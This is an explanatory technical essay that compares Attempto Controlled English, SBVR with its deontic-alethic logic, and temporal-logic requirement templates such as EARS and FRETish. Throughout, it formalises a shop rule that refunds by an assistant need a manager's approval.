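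Because the rules ignore subject matter, they sometimes produce a reading that no person would choose. In "A man sees a girl with a green dress", ACE attaches "with a green dress" to "sees", just as it would "with a telescope". Fuchs and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the rules sometimes force writers into stilted English. But the rules are predictable, so a writer who has learned the one for prepositional phrases knows how the parser will treat the next such phrase.

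"A" can mislead writers too. "A refund needs an approval" is a normal way to state a general rule in English, but in ACE "a" always means "there is at least one", so the sentence means only that some refund needs an approval. To state a general rule, writers use "every" or "if … then", which ACE treats as equivalent.

A pronoun such as "it" refers to the most recent available noun phrase that agrees with it in gender and number and is not the subject of the same verb. In "If an assistant refunds an order then a manager approves it", that phrase is "an order". English readers could also take "it" to mean the refund, but ACE pronouns refer only to noun phrases, and "refunds" is a verb here. A shop that wants managers to approve refunds rather than orders has to introduce a noun:

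> If an assistant makes a refund then a manager approves the refund.

Later sentences cannot refer back to certain noun phrases. A writer cannot follow "John does not enter a card" with "It is correct", because the text has not established that a card exists. The same applies to noun phrases inside a finished "if … then" sentence or after "can" or "must". Within a single conditional, however, the "then" part can refer back to noun phrases in the "if" part, as the refund rule does.

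### From the sentence to a formula

The Attempto Parsing Engine (APE) first identifies the refund rule's twelve words and their grammatical classes. The grammar requires a complete sentence after "if" and another after "then". In the "if" part, the noun phrase "an assistant" is the subject. "Refunds" is a transitive verb, so it takes an object, "an order". The "then" part has the same structure.

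APE then builds a discourse representation structure (DRS), a formula in box form that records the things a text has mentioned. It assigns each thing a variable, called a discourse referent. "An assistant" introduces A, and "an order" introduces B. The verb "refunds" introduces C, which stands for the act of refunding. In the "then" part, "a manager" introduces D and "approves" introduces E. "The order" introduces no new variable, because the parser links it to "an order" in the "if" part and reuses B.

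Fuchs, Kaljurand and Kuhn (2009), in *Discourse Representation Structures for ACE 6.5*, set out the notation through a long series of examples. In that notation, with indentation in place of drawn boxes, the refund rule becomes:

```
[]
   [A, B, C]
   object(A, assistant, countable, na, eq, 1)
   object(B, order, countable, na, eq, 1)
   predicate(C, refund, A, B)
   =>
   [D, E]
   object(D, manager, countable, na, eq, 1)
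   predicate(E, approve, D, B)
```

Each list in square brackets opens a box and names the referents that the box introduces. The list at the top belongs to the outer box, which contains the whole text. It is empty because the rule does not imply that any assistant or order exists. The two inner boxes hold the "if" part and the "then" part, with the arrow between them. The last four arguments of each "object" condition record that the noun is countable, there is no unit of measurement, and the number of things equals 1.

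The step from boxes to first-order logic is short. Referents in the "if" box get "for all", and referents in the "then" box get "there exists". Without the four arguments about quantity, the result is:

> ∀A ∀B ∀C ((object(A, assistant) ∧ object(B, order) ∧ predicate(C, refund, A, B)) → ∃D ∃E (object(D, manager) ∧ predicate(E, approve, D, B)))

In *Attempto Controlled English*, Fuchs and Kaljurand (2006) give an ACE text the same meaning as the logical formula it translates into. They also discuss defining a sentence's meaning as the set of inferences one can draw from it. This definition has the advantage of covering questions and commands, which are neither true nor false.

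APE also labels each condition with the sentence and word it came from. The refunding condition gets the label 1/4 because "refunds" is the fourth word of the first sentence. If a proof depends on that condition, a program can use the label to trace it back to the English text.

### Why ACE turns verbs into objects

A logician would usually write Order(B) and Refunds(A, B), with a separate predicate for each noun and verb. ACE instead uses a few fixed predicates, such as "object" and "predicate", and gives them the words themselves as arguments. Fuchs and colleagues call this notation reified, or "flat". To reify something is to treat it as a thing, which here lets the formula describe the act of refunding itself.

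One benefit is that adverbs and prepositional phrases can attach to the act. "An assistant quickly refunds an order in a shop" adds two conditions about C, one for "quickly" and one for "in a shop". A prover can drop these conditions to infer that an assistant refunds an order. If the place were an additional argument of Refunds, the formula would need a different predicate, and someone would have to write an axiom connecting it to the ordinary one.

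The fixed predicates also make general axioms possible. In first-order logic, a variable can stand for a thing but not for a predicate, so in the usual notation "three managers" and "three orders" would need separate axioms to establish that there are at least two of each. In ACE, the noun is an argument, so one axiom about "object" covers all nouns. Fuchs and Kaljurand add that reification keeps plurals, events and properties within first-order logic, where existing theorem provers can handle them. The drawbacks are that the domain must include many abstract things, such as groups and acts of refunding, and that the formulas are much longer than those in the usual notation.

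Reification does not solve the problem of the two shirts, where the assistant refunds part of an order one day and another part a week later. The formula distinguishes the two refunds, because C ranges over acts of refunding. But E is an act of approving B, the order, so a single approval satisfies the rule for both refunds. The version with "makes a refund" solves the problem because B is then the refund, and a manager has to approve each one.

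### "Must", "can", "should" and "may"

The refund conditional still describes what happens rather than what should happen. ACE can put part of a DRS in a modal box, and Fuchs and colleagues define such boxes for four auxiliary verbs. A later report, *Discourse representation structures for ACE 6.6* (2010), keeps both modal statements and the flat notation.

| Verb | Equivalent opening phrase | Operator | Negation |
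|---|---|---|---|
| can | It is possible that | ◇ | cannot: ¬◇ |
| must | It is necessary that | □ | does not have to: ¬□ |
| should | It is recommended that | SHOULD | should not: ¬SHOULD |
| may | It is admissible that | MAY | may not: ¬MAY |

The opening phrases express the same kind of modality as the verbs, but they can change its scope. Suppose a writer adds "must" to the refund rule in the most obvious place:

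> If an assistant refunds an order then a manager must approve the order.

ACE puts the subject of "must" outside the modal box and only the approving inside it. The sentence therefore means that there is a particular manager who must approve the order. A shop that is happy for any manager to do it should write "then it is necessary that a manager approves the order", which puts the manager inside the box too. Both versions also make the approval necessary only once a refund has occurred. To make the whole conditional necessary, as the operator O did earlier, the writer has to put the phrase at the front:

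> It is necessary that if an assistant refunds an order then a manager approves the order.

In ACE, "must" expresses necessity (□) and "can" expresses possibility (◇). The ACE 6.5 report refers to other work for how to translate them into first-order logic. The standard technique adds a situation to every condition, so that "refunds" becomes "refunds in situation w", and replaces □ and ◇ with quantifiers over accessible situations. The result is an ordinary first-order formula with an extra predicate for accessibility.

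This technique doesn't specify which situations are accessible. ACE has no separate operator for obligation, so a shop that writes "must" has to decide how its reasoning program will interpret the box. If the program treats the box as necessity, a record of an unapproved refund contradicts the rule. Under deontic logic, the refund breaks the rule, but the rule remains in force.

"Should" and "may" are even less precise, because Fuchs and colleagues define no general semantics for them and leave their interpretation to each application. A parser can translate "A customer may return an order", but a prover can't draw any inferences specific to MAY until someone supplies rules for it. In everyday English, "The assistant should not refund the order" normally advises against the refund, but ¬SHOULD means only that the refund is not recommended. ACE has no "must not", so the clearest way to write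 a complete ban is "It is necessary that no assistant refunds an order."

### Expressing "has approved"

ACE verbs have only the present tense. Diller, Strass and Wyner note in *Defeasible Ace Rules* that discourse representation structures can in general account for tense, but that ACE uses them only to resolve references such as "it" and "the order". The limit is therefore a design choice in ACE rather than a defect of the formalism.

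The passive does not indicate that an approval came first, because ACE treats "The order is approved by a manager" as another way to write "A manager approves the order". A passive must also name who performs the action. "The order is approved" is therefore valid only if the lexicon contains "approved" as an adjective, and the formula then gives the order a property called "approved" that has no connection with managers or with the verb "approve".

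Writers can mention times explicitly instead:

> If an assistant refunds an order at a time T then a manager approves the order at a time S and T is after S.

The parser attaches T to the act of refunding and S to the act of approving. An approval given a week after the refund no longer satisfies the rule, so most of the meaning of "has approved" is restored. But the parser gives "after" no built-in meaning, so a prover cannot infer that time runs in one direction. The shop has to add axioms such as "If a time X is after a time Y then Y is not after X." It also has to handle the case where a manager approves a refund at ten and withdraws the approval at eleven, since the sentence requires only that an approval occurred at some earlier time. ACE can express all this, but the result is much further from what a head of customer service would naturally write.

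### The paraphrase and the reasoner

APE gives the writer a paraphrase in ACE that makes the chosen reading easier to see. Fuchs and colleagues use the example "A customer inserts a card that is valid and has a code." The paraphrase splits it into three short sentences and labels each person or thing with a letter. The last sentence is "The customer A has a code C", so a writer who meant that the card has the code can see the mistake. If the writer inserts "that" before "has", the last sentence begins with "The card B".

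Paraphrases work well for problems of attachment and reference, but they help less when the writer has chosen the wrong concept, such as approval of orders instead of approval of refunds.

A reasoning program can find some errors that a paraphrase does not reveal. The Attempto reasoner, RACE, can check whether an ACE text is consistent, prove that one text follows from another, and answer questions about a text. Fuchs's *Reasoning in Attempto Controlled English* (2021) explains that users write all their input in ACE, receive output in ACE and English, and need no knowledge of logic or theorem proving. RACE adds its own axioms about plurals, numbers and equality, and justifies each result with a proof in ACE.

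Suppose the shop enters this text:

> If an assistant refunds an order then a manager approves the order. Ada is an assistant. Ada refunds an order.

RACE can answer yes to "Does a manager approve an order?" because the answer follows from the three sentences together. If the shop adds "No manager approves an order", the text becomes inconsistent.

Fuchs and Kaljurand distinguish several outcomes when somebody proposes a new rule. If the rule already follows from the text, it is redundant. If its negation follows, the shop has to drop the new rule or change the old ones. The new rule may also make part of the old text redundant, although finding such cases can take a lot of computation. If neither the rule nor its negation follows, Fuchs and Kaljurand consider the rule safe to add.

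"Safe" here means only that the text remains consistent. The earlier rule that the assistant refunds every damaged order passes this test. RACE can prove that the rule commits managers to approving those orders, but only if somebody thinks to ask whether it does.

### Translation into OWL and rule languages

Fuchs and colleagues list translation into and from web languages among the applications of ACE. The best known of these languages is OWL, the Web Ontology Language, which describes classes of things and the relations between pairs of them. OWL has no built-in counterpart to ACE's acts of refunding, so a verb becomes a direct relation again. In the notation of description logic, on which OWL is based, the refund rule is:

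> Order ⊓ ∃refunds⁻.Assistant ⊑ ∃approves⁻.Manager

The symbol ⊓ means "and", ⊑ means "is included in", and the raised minus sign reverses a relation, so "refunds" becomes "is refunded by". The statement means "every order that an assistant refunds is something that a manager approves." The version with times has no such direct translation, because refunding would then relate an assistant, an order and a time.

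Rule languages such as Datalog and Prolog work differently, by deriving new facts from recorded ones. The refund rule is awkward for them because its "then" part requires a manager to exist, and an ordinary Datalog rule cannot introduce a new individual. A rule that detects breaches fits better:

> If an assistant refunds an order and it is not provable that a manager approves the order then the order is suspicious.

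ACE uses the phrase "It is not provable that" for negation as failure, which treats a statement as false when the program cannot derive it. The Datalog monitor of Palumbo and colleagues treats negation the same way. "It is false that" would require a proof that no manager approved the order, which ordinary records seldom provide. Diller and colleagues have built a prototype that extends ACE to defeasible rules, which hold in general but allow exceptions.

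### Valid sentences with unintended meanings

ACE guarantees that a valid sentence has one meaning, but the meaning may surprise its author. A writer who wants to keep the negative form of the shop's rule might try this:

> If a manager does not approve an order then an assistant does not refund the order.

In English the sentence is close to the original rule. In ACE, "a manager does not approve an order" means that there is a manager who approves no order at all. "An order" is inside the negation, so "the order" cannot refer back to it and introduces a new order. The "then" part means that some assistant refunds no order. The whole sentence is therefore "if some manager approves nothing, then some assistant refunds nothing", which one idle assistant would satisfy whatever the others did. The intended rule needs a different form:

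> If there is an order and no manager approves the order then no assistant refunds the order.

This formula is logically equivalent to the formula for "If an assistant refunds an order then a manager approves the order." To choose the right wording, the writer has to know how ACE handles "a", "not" and "the", which English speakers are unlikely to look up.

Changing a noun can weaken a rule just as badly. If the writer ends the refund rule with "then a manager approves the purchase", most readers will understand "the purchase" as the order. ACE finds no earlier purchase, so it treats the phrase as "a purchase", and the assistant complies as long as some manager has approved some purchase. Misspelling a name carries a similar risk, because ACE accepts an unknown capitalised word as a new proper name. If someone types "Dnaa" for "Dana", the text then refers to a second person.

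Other unknown words can stop the parser. It reports where the problem is and suggests fixes, and it can often guess the word's class from context. Writers can also mark the class with a prefix, as in "n:web-page" for a noun or "v:backs-up" for a verb. Unknown words are a manageable nuisance for a shop, whose vocabulary is small and stable, but they would be a serious one for anybody translating policies from many fields.

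Reading ACE takes less training than writing it, although how well people understand it has to be tested separately. Attempto's *Authoring Tools for ACE* lists having to learn the restrictions as a problem with controlled languages in general. It suggests a predictive editor, which guides the writer so that only valid sentences can result. Such an editor would prevent "must not" and "unless", but it would allow the sentence about the idle assistant, since that sentence is valid. Having a language model write the ACE also spares people from learning the grammar. In either case, someone has to check that the valid sentence has the intended meaning.

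### The state of the tools

ACE has changed little in recent years. The DRS report for version 6.6 appeared in 2010, and Attempto's interpretation rules for version 6.7 are dated 1 August 2013. Work on the reasoner, RACE, continued for longer, and Fuchs published mathematical and functional extensions to it in 2021. The source code of the parser, APE, is open under the GNU LGPL, which permits modification, so a company that builds on ACE can maintain the parser on its own and should budget for doing so.

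## SBVR: business vocabulary, rules and their modal logic

ACE accepts any noun in its lexicon without a definition, and it uses the same operator for "must" in a fact of arithmetic and in a shop policy. Semantics of Business Vocabulary and Business Rules (SBVR) instead requires an organisation to define its concepts and the relations between them, and then to mark each rule as either part of a definition or a demand on behaviour. The Object Management Group (OMG) published version 1.0 in January 2008. The current version, 1.5, dates from December 2019, according to OMG's *Semantics Of Business Vocabulary And Business Rules* (2019). Most of the open issues in OMG's *Semantics of Business Vocabulary & Business Rules 1.6 Revision Task Force* are small, such as a typo and an error in a figure.

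### Terms, fact types and operators

An SBVR vocabulary starts with terms. The shop needs "assistant", "manager" and "order", each with a definition. It can also list names for individual people and things, such as "Dana". A *fact type*, which newer texts call a verb concept, joins terms with a verb:

> assistant refunds order
>
> manager approves order

A fact type is a pattern and has no truth value by itself. "Dana approves order 17" is a fact that fits the second pattern. In logic, a term becomes a one-place predicate, such as Order(o), and each of these fact types becomes a two-place predicate, such as Approves(m, o). The vocabulary therefore supplies most of the signature and the labelling that the ACE parser leaves to the user.

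A rule adds quantifiers and a modal operator to one or more fact types. *SBVR Speaks*, a series by the standard's team, describes two styles for writing rules. The prefixed style puts the operator at the front of the sentence, and the embedded style puts it next to the verb.

| Kind of rule | Prefixed style | Embedded style |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | It is obligatory that | must |
| Behavioural | It is prohibited that | must not |
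| Behavioural | It is permitted that | may |
| Definitional | It is necessary that | always |
| Definitional | It is impossible that | never |
| Definitional | It is possible that | sometimes |

The team's example comes from a fictitious car rental company. "It is obligatory that each rental has at most three additional drivers" and "A rental must have at most three additional drivers" express the same rule:

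> O ∀x (Rental(x) → ∃≤3 y (AdditionalDriver(y) ∧ Has(x, y)))

The symbol ∃≤3 means "there are at most three". The embedded style comes from RuleSpeak, a notation that business consultants have used with clients since the 1990s. SBVR standardises meanings and leaves the wording open. Its own Structured English is one possible notation, and tools can comply with the standard without using it.

### The refund rule in both styles

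RuleSpeak allows "must not", so the shop's original sentence is closer to SBVR than to ACE. However, Ross, in *The RuleSpeak® Business Rule Notation*, advises writers to avoid double negatives. He changes a ban on withdrawals "if the account is not active" into a rule that a withdrawal "may be made only if the account is active". The refund rule can follow the same pattern:

> Prefixed: It is permitted that an assistant refunds an order only if at least one manager approves the order.
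>
> Embedded: An assistant may refund an order only if at least one manager approves the order.

Despite the word "may", neither version gives the assistant permission to do anything. Ross groups this form with the prohibitions, and the formula is an obligation:

> O ∀a ∀o ((Assistant(a) ∧ Order(o) ∧ Refunds(a, o)) → ∃m (Manager(m) ∧ Approves(m, o)))

This is the "if not" sense of "unless", so a separate ban on refunding gift cards would still apply, though a casual reader of the English could easily conclude the opposite. In *SBVR — missing definitions*, a comment on the 2006 draft, Linehan asked OMG to define such "only if" forms by their logical equivalents. OMG closed the issue as resolved before version 1.0.

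The formula omits the tense of "has approved". OMG's *Semantics of Business Vocabulary and Business Rules Specification* (2006) provides no special treatment of tenses, but it offers *objectification*, which turns a state or event into a thing that other fact types can refer to. The shop could define the fact type "event occurs before event" and use it to require that the approval occur before the refund. ACE automatically introduces a variable for every act, whereas an SBVR author has to add one explicitly.

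### Rules that hold by definition and rules that people can break

A definitional rule describes what the organisation takes things to be. Its modality is alethic, meaning that it concerns necessity, and nothing can violate it. Halpin, who worked on the logic behind SBVR, gives the example in *Verbalizing Business Rules (Part 16)* that each employee was born on at most one date. A behavioural rule is deontic, meaning that it imposes an obligation, such as not smoking in the office, that people can fail to meet. Both Halpin's article and the 2006 specification state that the choice between the two kinds affects only how a system enforces the rule.

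The choice between necessity and obligation has a large effect on the refund rule. Suppose the assistant refunds order 18 without approval, and the payment system sends the transaction to the shop's records. If the shop has marked the rule as a necessity, the records must never contradict it. OMG suggests rejecting the change or compensating for it in some way. A system that rejects the change reports an invalid entry, and the customer has money that the records do not show. An auditor who later searches for unapproved refunds will find none. If the shop has marked the rule as an obligation, the system stores the refund and reports that the assistant broke the rule. SBVR leaves the next step, such as alerting a manager, to the shop.

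The opposite mistake, treating part of a definition as an obligation, also causes problems. "Each refund is for exactly one order" is part of what the shop means by a refund. If the shop marks it as an obligation, the system will accept a corrupted record with no order number and report misconduct by the assistant.

A writer can easily make a rule definitional by mistake, because SBVR normally assumes necessity when a sentence contains no modal word. "Each order that an assistant refunds is approved by a manager" is therefore definitional, and becomes behavioural only if it begins with "It is obligatory that". Halpin recommends always writing out the deontic operator.

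Business Rules Journal's *The Two Fundamental Kinds of Business Rules* classes rules about behaviour as deontic even when a business automates both the activity and the rules. This is the safer choice for the shop, even if a gateway makes the rule look unbreakable by blocking every unapproved request from the software agent. The gateway could fail, or a refund could go out through another channel, and in either case the shop needs a record of the breach.

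### Gaps in the standard's own logic

The 2006 specification handles a typical rule by removing the modal operator from the formula and keeping it as a tag. A state of the records is a model if it makes all the non-deontic formulas true. The model is "permitted" if it also makes the content of every obligation true, and "forbidden" otherwise. This is enough for comparing records with rules, and it doesn't require choosing a particular modal logic. However, *Logical Formalization of Semantic Business Vocabulary and Rules* (Solomakhin, 2011) shows through a series of counterexamples that the approach is inadequate for comparing rules with one another.

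One of them fits the shop. Suppose the rules impose three obligations concerning order 18:

- If the assistant refunds the order, a manager approves it.
- The assistant refunds the order, because it arrived damaged.
- No manager approves the order, because the shop is investigating the supplier.

Nobody can meet all three obligations. Standard deontic logic exposes the conflict because the first two together entail that a manager ought to approve the order, which contradicts the third. Under the specification's definition, however, a state in which the assistant refunds the order without approval is just a forbidden model. The checker therefore reports that the assistant broke the refund rule, even though the problem is that the rules conflict.

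The checker handles permissions less well, because the definition of a permitted model mentions only obligations. A shop could require approval for every refund and also permit an unapproved one, and the checker would not detect the conflict. The specification also treats necessity and obligation separately. Solomakhin gives the example of "It is necessary to breathe" and "It is permitted not to breathe", which the specification's tags cannot identify as a conflict.

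OMG has since revised some of the definitions. For version 1.2, it redefined a necessarily true proposition as one that holds in all possible worlds. An issue about the formal logic interpretation was still on its list for version 1.5.

### First-order deontic-alethic logic

*Logic-based reasoning support for SBVR*, by Solomakhin, Franconi and Mosca, supplied a full logic called first-order deontic-alethic logic (FODAL). Its two basic operators are □ for necessity and O for obligation, and it defines the others from them: possibility (◇φ) is ¬□¬φ, permission (Pφ) is ¬O¬φ, and prohibition (Fφ) is O¬φ.

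The situations in FODAL are states of the organisation's records. From each state, one accessibility relation leads to the states that are possible and another to the states that are acceptable. The things that exist can differ between states, since orders come and go. Besides the usual principles for quantifiers and for reasoning inside each operator, the logic includes these:

> □φ → φ
>
> □φ → □□φ
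>
> Oφ → Pφ
>
> □φ → Oφ

The first two belong to S4, a standard logic of necessity. The third comes from standard deontic logic and rules out an obligation to do something forbidden. The fourth connects the operators by making whatever is necessary obligatory, which amounts to requiring that every acceptable state is possible. In the breathing example, the necessity to breathe therefore entails an obligation to breathe, which contradicts the permission not to. FODAL has no axiom Oφ → φ, so a broken rule doesn't make the records inconsistent. Solomakhin and colleagues proved that the axioms are sound and complete, so they yield exactly the formulas that are true in every structure of this kind. Since O follows standard deontic logic, FODAL also has that logic's paradoxes.

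### Checking a set of rules

FODAL contains first-order logic, so no algorithm can decide every question about it. Solomakhin and colleagues therefore restricted the form of the rules. Each rule may have only one modal operator, which must stand in front of an ordinary first-order formula with no free variables. A set of such rules is consistent exactly when each of the following is satisfiable:

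1. all the necessities together;
2. all the obligations together with the necessities;
3. each possibility, taken singly, with the necessities;
4. each permission, taken singly, with the obligations and the necessities.

The tests can be separate because no operator is nested inside another. For example, each permission has to be true in at least one acceptable state, and that state can differ from one permission to the next.

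The fourth test can find a conflict that the shop's earlier rules concealed. The refund rule is satisfiable together with "The assistant refunds every order that arrives damaged". Suppose the shop also writes down that managers are free to withhold approval:

> It is permitted that at least one order that arrives damaged is approved by no manager.

The fourth test now needs a state that contains such an order. The rule about damaged orders requires the assistant to refund it, and the refund rule requires a manager's approval, so the test fails. The set would pass if "It is possible that" replaced "It is permitted that", because possibilities only have to be compatible with the necessities. Stating permissions is therefore useful even though they can never be broken.

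Each test is still a question in first-order logic, so it may never finish. Solomakhin and colleagues offer two ways round this. One is to translate FODAL into QK, a first-order modal logic with a single □ and no conditions on which states are accessible. A marker, Π, is true in the states that are possible but unacceptable, and Oψ becomes □(¬Π → ψ), meaning that ψ is true in every accessible state that is acceptable. Parts of such logics were already known to be decidable, and the translation carries these results over to FODAL. One decidable part contains the rules that need at most two variables. The refund rule qualifies, because one variable can stand for the order while the other stands first for the assistant and then for the manager.

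The other way, which their software uses, is to write the rules in ALCQI, a description logic that is a fragment of the web language OWL 2. The Q indicates that the logic allows counting, as in "at least two", and the I that it allows relations to be reversed. The OWL version of the refund rule given earlier needs only reversal. With counting, the shop could also require that each approval cover at most one refund. Satisfiability in ALCQI is decidable, but checking it can take a lot of computation.

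The software takes rules in ORM2, a modelling notation that SBVR recognises, and passes them to one of two existing OWL reasoners. It reports whether a conflict comes from the necessities, the obligations or both, and lists the concepts involved. The demonstration merges two conceptual models. One has the rule "Each car rental is insured by exactly one credit card", while the other classes luxury rentals as car rentals and obliges each to have at least two cards. Strictly, these rules are satisfiable, because a company with no luxury rentals obeys them all. The software still finds the problem because it checks for concepts that can never have instances.

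The first printed formula for this example, ∀x ∃₁y (CarRental(x) ∧ Insured(x, y)), has "and" where the English needs "if … then", so it implies that everything is a car rental. Brunello and colleagues found errors of this sort throughout the datasets they audited, and specialists evidently make them too.

The software cannot handle several kinds of rule, including ring constraints, which restrict how a thing may be related to itself. Halpin's examples include a ban on reviewing one's own paper. A rule against managers approving refunds to themselves has the same form, so a shop could not use the software to check it. The software can export rules to OWL 2, but it exports only the necessities, so the file would omit the refund rule.

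### Operators inside a rule

Halpin observes that most business rules have a single operator that governs the whole sentence. People do not always write it at the front, however. Someone might begin the refund rule with "For each order, it is obligatory that", which puts O inside the quantifier. The 2006 specification moves it out with an equivalence known as a Barcan formula:

> ∀x O F(x) ≡ O ∀x F(x)

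This is safe if the same things exist in every state. FODAL allows different things to exist in different states, so the two sides can differ. The left side covers the orders that exist now, while the right side, which is the one a shop wants, covers the orders that exist in each acceptable state, including ones that no customer has placed yet.

Conditionals raise a harder question. The specification's example is a rule that if a company issues an invoice on some date, then it is obligatory that the customer pays within 30 days. To bring O to the front, the specification relies on another equivalence:

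> p → O q ≡ O(p → q)

Solomakhin showed that this fails in standard deontic logic. Let p be "the assistant refunds order 17" and q be "a manager approves order 17". If the assistant doesn't refund the order, p is false, so the left side is true whatever the shop's policy is. The right side is false if the shop allows unapproved refunds. The specification acknowledges that some deontic logics prohibit the formula but calls it intuitively acceptable, and relies on a business expert to confirm that the final wording has the intended meaning. It also leaves open how to formalise the 30 days, since the rule compares states at different times.

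Some rules mention other rules. The specification's "nasty example" forbids a department from adopting a rule that obliges all its employees to be male. A department that happens to employ only men does not break this ban. An AI assistant could easily need a similar rule, such as "The assistant must not accept a customer's claim that a refund is obligatory." Here, the obligation is part of the customer's claim. The specification's workaround replaces the inner operator with a specially named predicate, "obligates the actualization of", and leaves human readers to interpret much of its meaning. FODAL's consistency test excludes nested operators.

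### From a regulation to a decision

Lévy and Nazarenko (2013), in *Formalization of Natural Language Regulations through SBVR Structured English*, use SBVR as the middle stage between a published regulation and a working program. First, a subject expert selects the relevant passages and rewrites them as separate SBVR rules. The expert replaces synonyms with a single term, splits long sentences, and states conditions that were implicit in the context. Second, an engineer works with the expert to turn these rules into decisions that a program can make. The third step translates the decisions into the program's rule language.

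One example is a guide to an American tax credit, which states that the adjusted gross income of applicants with one qualifying child "must be less than $29,666". The first step adds the missing condition that the person is applying for the credit, changes "one" to "exactly one", and places "it is obligatory that" before the income limit. The second step removes the obligation, because the limit is a condition for receiving the credit, not an order to earn less. The resulting decision rule states that an applicant with one child and an income of more than $29,666 does not qualify.

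Lévy and Nazarenko took the example from a blogger, Haley, who points out that "must" is misleading here. A definitional rule about who qualifies would have been correct from the start. The last version also changes the limit, since the guide excludes an applicant who earns exactly $29,666 and the decision rule does not.

For the refund rule, the second step might produce this:

> If an assistant requests a refund of an order and no manager approves the order then the request is non-compliant.

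The engineer then adds an action, such as rejecting the request. Regulations seldom specify such actions, and Lévy and Nazarenko leave the choice to people who know the application. The decision rule is easy to run, but it has no modal operator, so the shop cannot test it against a permission and should keep the SBVR version for that purpose.

Lévy and Nazarenko illustrate their method with examples but do not measure how long it takes or how often two experts agree. The first step was difficult to automate at the time. A program they cite translated 80% of simple statements, with at most two clauses each, into SBVR but failed on complex ones. Language models might do better, but work from 2025 or 2026 in which they produce SBVR is hard to find. *Business as Rulesual* (2025), a benchmark for extracting business rules with language models, uses a simpler format. Each condition consists of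 a category, a comparison and a value, as in "approval status equals approved", and leads to an action. This format cannot express quantifiers or distinguish obligation from necessity.

### Comparison with ACE

SBVR's vocabulary prevents some mistakes that ACE allows. ACE accepts a refund rule that ends with "approves the purchase", but a formal SBVR rule may use only the fact types in the vocabulary, so a tool can reject "manager approves purchase" if the shop has never defined it. SBVR also has separate operators for obligation and necessity, while ACE has only □.

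ACE has a much stricter grammar than SBVR Structured English. In ACE, "a" has a single meaning, whereas SBVR explains that in Structured English it can mean "every" or "at least one", depending on the context and the rules of English. So "A rental must have at most three additional drivers" applies to all rentals, as an ordinary reader would expect. But "A supervisor must read a complaint" has several readings, and a writer has to use "each" and "at least one" to exclude the wrong ones.

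SBVR is also weak on the order in which "and" and "or" combine. Suppose an assistant may refund an order only if a manager approves it and the order is damaged or the order is late. This rule could mean that every refund needs a manager's approval, or that a late order needs none. Someone reported the lack of clear precedence between operators as an issue with version 1.0, and OMG deferred it again in version 1.5. Until OMG settles it, two tools that comply with the standard could translate the same sentence into different formulas.

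## Requirement templates that translate into temporal logic

ACE and SBVR can express "has approved", but only if the author specifies the order of events by hand. Temporal logic has operators for the order of events, and some template languages for requirements translate into it automatically.

### The refund rule over time

Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a run of a system as a sequence of moments. A statement such as "the assistant refunds order 17" can be true at some moments and false at others, and LTL's operators let a formula at one moment refer to other moments. The operator "once", which refers to earlier moments, comes from a common extension of LTL.

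| Operator | Meaning at a given moment |
|---|---|
| next p | p is true at the next moment |
| eventually p | p is true now or at some later moment |
| always p | p is true now and at every later moment |
| p until q | q becomes true now or later, and p is true at every moment before that |
| p weak until q | the same, except that q may never become true, in which case p stays true for ever |
| p releases q | q stays true up to and including the moment when p becomes true, or for ever if p never does |
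| once p | p is true now or was true at some earlier moment |

For a single order, let "refund" stand for "the assistant refunds the order" and "approved" for "a manager approves the order". The shop's rule becomes:

> always (refund → once approved)

Now suppose that the following happens:

| Moment | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | A customer asks for a refund of order 17. |
| 2 | The assistant refunds order 17. |
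| 3 | Dana, a manager, approves order 17. |

This run satisfies the timeless formula because the assistant refunded order 17 and a manager approved the order. It violates the temporal formula at moment 2, when no manager has approved anything yet. If Dana had approved the order at moment 1, the run would satisfy both formulas.

A program can check the temporal formula with one bit of memory per order. The bit starts at 0 and changes to 1 when a manager approves the order. If the assistant refunds the order while the bit is 0, the program reports a breach. It never has to wait for later events, so formulas about the past suit runtime monitors well.

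With the people and orders put back, the rule is:

> always ∀o (Refunds(assistant, o) → once ∃m (Manager(m) ∧ Approves(m, o)))

Here "once" covers both Approves(m, o) and Manager(m), so the approver must have been a manager when approving. If it covered only Approves(m, o), the approver would have to be a manager at the time of the refund. An approval that Dana gave as a trainee would start to count when she was promoted, and a manager's approvals would stop counting when they left the company.

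The rule also has a version that looks forwards:

> (¬refund) weak until approved

Logicians sometimes call weak until "unless", and this formula is close to the shop's original sentence. At the start of a run, the formula is equivalent to the version with "once". The ordinary "until" would wrongly require a manager to approve every order eventually, including orders that nobody wants to return.

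### EARS

The Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS) is a set of templates that Rolls-Royce developed for its own requirements. It sorts requirements by keyword. Darif and colleagues list five basic kinds, and a sixth that combines the keywords. In the shop, the five might look like this:

| Kind | Keyword | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ubiquitous | none | The assistant shall record every refund. |
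| Event-driven | When | When a customer requests a refund, the assistant shall ask a manager for approval. |
| State-driven | While | While an order has no manager's approval, the assistant shall not refund the order. |
| Unwanted behaviour | If … then | If the assistant attempts an unapproved refund, then the payment system shall reject it. |
| Optional feature | Where | Where the shop sells gift cards, the assistant shall refund gift-card purchases to the card. |

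The refund rule fits the "while" template easily. The "if … then" template is also useful because it prompts the author to decide what should happen when something goes wrong, which the original rule doesn't specify. EARS is easy to learn, and many companies use it.

However, EARS has no built-in logic. The event-driven example does not specify whether the assistant has to ask the manager immediately or at some later point. A team that wants formulas has to settle such questions itself by defining what each template means.

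Garanina, Zyubin and Anureev (2025), in *Developing controlled natural language for formal specification patterns using AI assistants*, worked in the opposite direction. They started from one temporal formula with six slots, including a trigger, a reaction and a delay, and had an AI assistant write English sentences for different ways of filling the slots. Every sentence therefore has a formula from the start, but the formula can still be wrong. One of their examples is a hand dryer that must continue to operate if it is on and hands are under it. With the values they give for the slots, the formula reduces to:

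> always ((hands ∧ on) → on)

Every dryer satisfies this, including one that switches itself off a moment later. To require the dryer to keep running, the formula would need "next on" after the arrow.

### FRETish and its fields

FRETish comes with both a template and a logic. It is the input language of the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET), an open-source program from NASA's Ames Research Center. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, describe the current version, in which a requirement has up to seven fields:

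| Field | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| scope | the mode of operation in which the requirement applies | in sale mode |
| condition | what brings the requirement into force | upon refund_requested |
| component (mandatory) | the part of the system that has to comply | Assistant |
| shall (mandatory) | that the sentence is a requirement | shall |
| probability | how likely the timed response must be | with probability >= 0.99 |
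| timing | when the response must hold | before refund_paid |
| response (mandatory) | what must be true | satisfy manager_approved |

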